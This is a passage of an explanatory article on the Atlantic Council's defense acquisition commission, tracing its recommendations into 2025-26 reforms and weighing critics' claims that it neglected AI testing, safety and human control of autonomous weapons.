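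Matthew Kroenig of the Atlantic Council later gave a higher figure at the launch of a report by the Council's follow-up panel on software-defined warfare. He claimed that policymakers had adopted over 70 percent of an earlier acquisition commission's recommendations, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Software is eating the DoD*, which does not break the figure down. That would mean at least eight of the ten recommendations, and the table above reaches eight only if every partial measure counts, regardless of who prompted it. Kroenig may instead have counted the dozens of smaller proposals within the ten.

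The commission's own targets are a stricter test. DoD and Congress missed its targets for portfolios, reprogramming and the date of the new requirements process.

### Reform in 2025 and 2026

Several of the commission's ideas got further after it ended, when many other people were also promoting them. In December 2024 Senator Roger Wicker, the incoming chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, published a reform plan and a bill to carry it out, the FoRGED Act, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Incoming SASC head lays out acquisition reform vision* (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisition Reform* describes the bill as covering DoD's acquisition organizations, buying process, suppliers and budgeting.

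People from the commission were close to this effort. Lofgren, by then an established member of Wicker's committee staff, explained the bill on Building the Base, a podcast co-hosted by James "Hondo" Geurts, who had been one of the fourteen commissioners. Geurts also testified at the committee's hearing on acquisition reform in January 2025. In his remarks at that hearing, published by his office, Wicker mentioned an earlier hearing on the PPBE commission. No congressional hearing or committee report appears to mention the Atlantic Council's commission by name.

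In June 2025 the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee, Republican Mike Rogers and Democrat Adam Smith, introduced their own bill, the SPEED Act, on requirements, the acquisition workforce and commercial technology. Field (2025), in *The SPEED and FoRGED Acts Compared*, expected Congress to combine the two bills in the next NDAA. The committee's summary of the FY26 NDAA, *Fostering Innovation & Technology*, lists regional outreach centers for DIU and incentives for contracting managers to look for off-the-shelf products before signing costly new contracts. Both measures are consistent with recommendation 4, but also with almost every other reform plan of the period.

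Recommendation 10 and section 811 would both have revised JCIDS, the old requirements process. DoD went further and ordered an end to it in August 2025.

That November, the U.S. Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* introduced portfolio acquisition executives, with authority to "direct program outcomes, move money, and quickly adjust system features". This change applies recommendation 1 on a much larger scale. In the Navy, the new executives also control contracting, technical staff and maintenance, according to the service's *Navy Reshapes Warfighting Acquisition System*. The Navy has since moved program offices from Okano's former organization into a new munitions portfolio, according to DVIDS, the military's news service.

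The commission may have helped make portfolios familiar, but DoD already had a directive on managing capabilities as portfolios, and William LaPlante, its acquisition chief, was promoting the approach while the commission was at work. DoD has adopted the commission's management model without the budget flexibility that was supposed to come with it. Appropriators kept their limits on moving money in January 2026, so the new executives face the same obstacle as Okano.

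## Did the commission neglect AI safety, testing and autonomous weapons?

The commission wanted DoD to buy AI and autonomous systems faster, but none of its ten recommendations deals with making them safe, sets a standard that an AI system must meet before troops use it, or discusses human control of weapons. The final report never mentions DoD Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, although DoD had reissued it in January 2023, three months before the interim report.

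Whether this was neglect depends largely on how well the rest of DoD was handling safety. In 2023 the commission could reasonably have assumed that other offices and rules dealt with safety adequately, but that assumption looks less reasonable after the cuts of 2025 and 2026.

### AI and testing in the final report

The word "safety" appears once in the text by McNamara and colleagues, in a case study about protecting special operations troops. AI and autonomy appear as technologies to buy. The Navy's Task Force 59, for example, combined its sea drones with AI and had logged more than 35,000 hours of operations by January 2023. Air Force Special Operations Command wanted drones that could work in teams without a human steering them. At a five-day event at Camp Roberts in California, drones flew around obstacles using their own software and reported what they saw. A start-up that did well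 there won a $60 million contract.

The report also counts Replicator as progress on recommendation 9, which would create more units like the Space Development Agency. Hicks, the deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. McNamara and colleagues did not discuss how DoD would test so many systems on that schedule. DoD's chief digital and AI officer appears in the recommendations only as the builder of a tool for searching budget data.

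The commission mentions testing several times, usually in a list. It recommends that portfolio managers expand shared testing facilities, that acquisition staff be trained in "testing, experimentation, exercises, rapid deliveries, and iteration", and that a team look for ways to move prototypes into production, including testing. One case study describes the Army choosing a small surveillance drone after "rigorous testing" of five finalists. These proposals are sensible, and shared facilities could allow more testing, but the commission doesn't explain in any recommendation who could stop a system that failed, or how independent testers would keep up with faster buying.

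The bridge fund in recommendation 8 raises the problem most directly. In the commission's hypothetical example, a company demonstrates a swarm of small undersea surveillance drones at a 2024 naval exercise. It gets a contract within sixty days for a small production run, and the Navy deploys the drones in 2025. The case for buying them rests on the exercise and commanders' opinion that it went well. A small first run would leave time for more tests before a larger order, but the example does not include any.

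The commission planned to judge the fund by how many technologies reached troops and how many companies took part in exercises. None of its success measures for any recommendation would count accidents or systems that DoD had to withdraw. The closest the commission comes to describing a failed test is a hypothetical Army pilot that finds a new material is not worth its cost.

### Who made the criticism?

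No arms-control or AI-safety organization appears to have criticized the commission by name for these omissions. The watchdogs who named it in 2023 wrote about money and prices. The charge that it neglected safety therefore rests on what its report leaves out and on others' wider argument about military AI.

The closest criticism that names its target is of the Atlantic Council's next panel, the Commission on Software-Defined Warfare. Esper co-chaired it with Mung Chiang, the president of Purdue University, and Christine Fox, a former acting deputy defense secretary. Its final report, *Atlantic Council Commission on Software-Defined Warfare* (McNamara, Modigliani and Nurkin, 2025), came out on 27 March 2025 with nine recommendations, one of them entirely about testing.

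Responsible Statecraft took that recommendation as a plan to test weapons in simulators instead of in real life. Its example was the F-35 fighter, whose simulator was meant to show how the aircraft would perform against heavy air defenses. The simulator took more than seven years to develop, and DoD finished the F-35's tests in it only in September 2023. Meanwhile, DoD kept buying the aircraft as fast as if it had already passed. This is good evidence that simulator projects can run late and that DoD will buy aircraft before it finishes testing them, but not that a working simulator gives bad results.

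The magazine also overstated the recommendation, which does not call for an end to live tests. The commission proposed giving the Test Resource Management Center, the DoD office responsible for test ranges, the money and digital infrastructure to support tests during development and under operational conditions. It separately recommended testing hardware and software together.

The same recommendation contains a riskier proposal that the article does not discuss. The center would work with industry on letting "more mature vendors" certify their own products, so that DoD's testers would no longer be a bottleneck. The center would help set the thresholds, so companies could not invent their own. But a company would produce the evidence that its own product had passed, and a sale would depend on the result.

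William Hartung of the Quincy Institute warned in the article that promises of speed can end in "eliminating essential functions like independent evaluations of weapons cost and performance". He was speaking generally, but self-certification is a good example of what he feared. Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University, objected to the panel's preference for commercial software. He said DoD would be "entirely at the mercy of these firms" if it stopped developing its own.

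The article's complaint that the authors "barely mention AI" is weak, since the panel's first recommendation is to invest in data and shared tools for AI. The article also treats an example about automatic target recognition in the Army's 101st Airborne Division as a real use of AI, but the report labels it "notional". In the example, soldiers experiment with the software until they have a "minimum viable product", a first usable version. Senior leaders then plan to add it to the Army's new command system. Nobody in the example checks how often the software mistakes a civilian truck for a military one.

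The software panel proposed measures of quality, which the earlier commission had not. It wanted DoD to release updates more than once a week, fix critical faults in less than a day, and keep the share of software changes that cause disruptions below 10 percent. The panel acknowledged that quality and speed can conflict. But these measures are standard for commercial software, and target-recognition software could meet them all and still pick the wrong targets.

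### Is faster adoption more dangerous?

An AI system that has learned from examples can fail in conditions unlike those examples, and it may give no sign that it is failing. A test result is therefore good evidence only about conditions similar to the test, and an enemy will look for conditions that the testers missed. After the flights at Camp Roberts, the start-up was due to deploy teams of drones the following year in places without satellite navigation or communications. Five days of flying around obstacles in California could not have shown how the drones would behave there.

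Software updates also make testing harder. DoD designed much of its testing for hardware that stays the same for years, but an update can change a weapon's behavior overnight. If the supplier sends a new version every week, testers may still be working on the old one when the next one arrives.

Critics argue that commercial incentives make companies field products too early. González, in *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex*, a paper for Brown University's Costs of War project, traces the pressure to venture capital. Investors want to sell a start-up or list it on the stock market within a few years, so the company has to show a prototype quickly and move into production, possibly "before adequate testing has occurred". Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London made a related argument in the journal *Finance and Society* in 2025. Venture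 capital depends on very fast growth and disrupting existing markets, and Schwarz asked what happens when armed forces, which must make ethical decisions about life and death, adopt the same habits. Venture investment in American defense start-ups doubled between 2019 and 2022.

The Quincy Institute's *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare* says that some companies and their allies in government are pressing ahead with AI weapons "despite many unanswered questions about the costs and risks involved". The companies it names include Palantir, one of the commission's sponsors.

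These critics explain the incentive well but have less evidence that it has caused harm. The summary of González's paper estimates that Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet received at least $28 billion from military and intelligence agencies between 2018 and 2022, and counts at least fifty former defense officials working in venture capital and private equity. These figures show who profits from military AI, but not that a rushed product failed in use. Established contractors have also long started production too early, as with the F-35. But recommendations 5 and 6 were meant to bring more venture capital into defense. If González is right about the incentive, the commission would have strengthened it without adding anything to counter it.

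The last step in the argument, that shorter reviews leave less time to find faults, depends on which part of the process gets shorter. The delays that the bridge fund was meant to cut come mostly from paperwork and funding, and DoD could shorten those without reducing testing. The risk arises when a single deadline covers the whole process, including testing, as in the sixty-day example.

Supporters of faster buying can reply that early trials with troops are a form of testing, and often a better one than formal review. In another of the commission's case studies, US Northern Command, which defends North America, worked directly with a company on command software from 2017. Staff reported problems and the company fixed them in the next release. The system this software was due to replace had gone through the normal process and had never met its users' needs. Trials like this are good at finding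 confusing or useless software, but they are much less likely to find a fault that appears once in a thousand uses. The people running them may also already want the product.

Delay can also lead to deaths. Army units heading to Syria and Afghanistan often bought Chinese drones because they needed surveillance that DoD was not supplying. DoD grounded the drones in 2019 as a security risk. The slow process had not protected these soldiers from unvetted technology, because they had bought it themselves.

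This is a strong argument for buying surveillance drones quickly, but a weaker one for rushing a weapon that selects its own targets, because a mistake can kill the wrong person. The commission could have proposed fast approval for low-risk products and slower approval for such weapons, but its bridge fund would have treated both alike.

Better testing would not solve every problem either. Responsible Statecraft cited a +972 Magazine report that Israel used software called Lavender to score almost everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to be a militant, with a false positive rate of 10 percent. If that account is right, more testing would only have confirmed that rate, and the problem was the decision to use the software anyway. Rules on human control are meant to govern such decisions.

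### Could the commission rely on other safeguards?

The best defense of the commission is that its subject was procurement and that DoD already had rules on AI. Esper himself, as defense secretary, approved five ethical principles in February 2020, under which DoD's AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

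DoD also has an independent testing office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to Congress. Major programs cannot go into full production until it has reported. But many of the small commercial products that interested the commission would not count as major programs.

The point about procurement is not very convincing, since the commission interpreted its subject broadly. Its recommendations cover security clearances, the design of a government website and the rules on which companies can receive research grants. Testing is at least as close to the subject, because a commander who cannot tell whether an AI system is reliable has good reason not to adopt it. Faster buying would also send more products to DoD's reviewers and testers. The commission asked for more staff for the Defense Innovation Unit and for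 the agency that handles security clearances, but not for the testing office.

The existing rules also had weaknesses. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the directive's phrase about human judgment has never had a clear definition. Both the directive and the ethical principles are DoD policy, so a defense secretary can change them without a vote in Congress. The FY24 NDAA required DoD to tell Congress about any change to the directive within thirty days, but did not give Congress a veto.

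The testing office has since lost much of its capacity. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 46 people, about half its previous size. DoD's budget request for FY27 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, although Congress does not have to agree.

The commission's plan depended on safeguards that it did not mention or try to protect, though it is not responsible for cuts that came more than a year after its final report. A recommendation to fund independent testing alongside faster buying would have fitted easily into the report, and would have let opponents of the cuts quote a former Republican defense secretary in support.

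### What has Congress done since?

Congress has started to write some of the missing rules. In the FY26 NDAA, which became law in December 2025, it ordered DoD to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee to prepare for AI systems more advanced than today's and for their risks. It also ordered a team to develop common standards for assessing the AI models DoD uses. These measures should give DoD better information about its AI, but they do not restrict which weapons it can field.

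The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the FY27 NDAA, which it finished on 10 June 2026. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write the directive's review process into law and specify what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it chose its targets. The draft would also set testing criteria and ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not include the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

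Under the draft, DoD would also keep a central record of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The commission could have asked for such a record as a success measure.

The committee's draft largely accepts lethal autonomous weapons and urges DoD to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. It treats safeguards as compatible with fast adoption, which undercuts the idea that the commission had to choose between them. But the draft would make the testing office responsible for showing that these weapons work against an enemy who adapts, which the office would struggle to do with a third of its budget.

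None of this was law by mid-October 2026. The full House had passed its version of the bill, but for the Senate version, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) still relied on the committee's text. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls on lawmakers to include strong protections for safety, ethics and legal obligations in the bill. Negotiations with the House could still change or remove the Senate committee's rules, as happened in 2023 to several proposals on the commission's own progress list.
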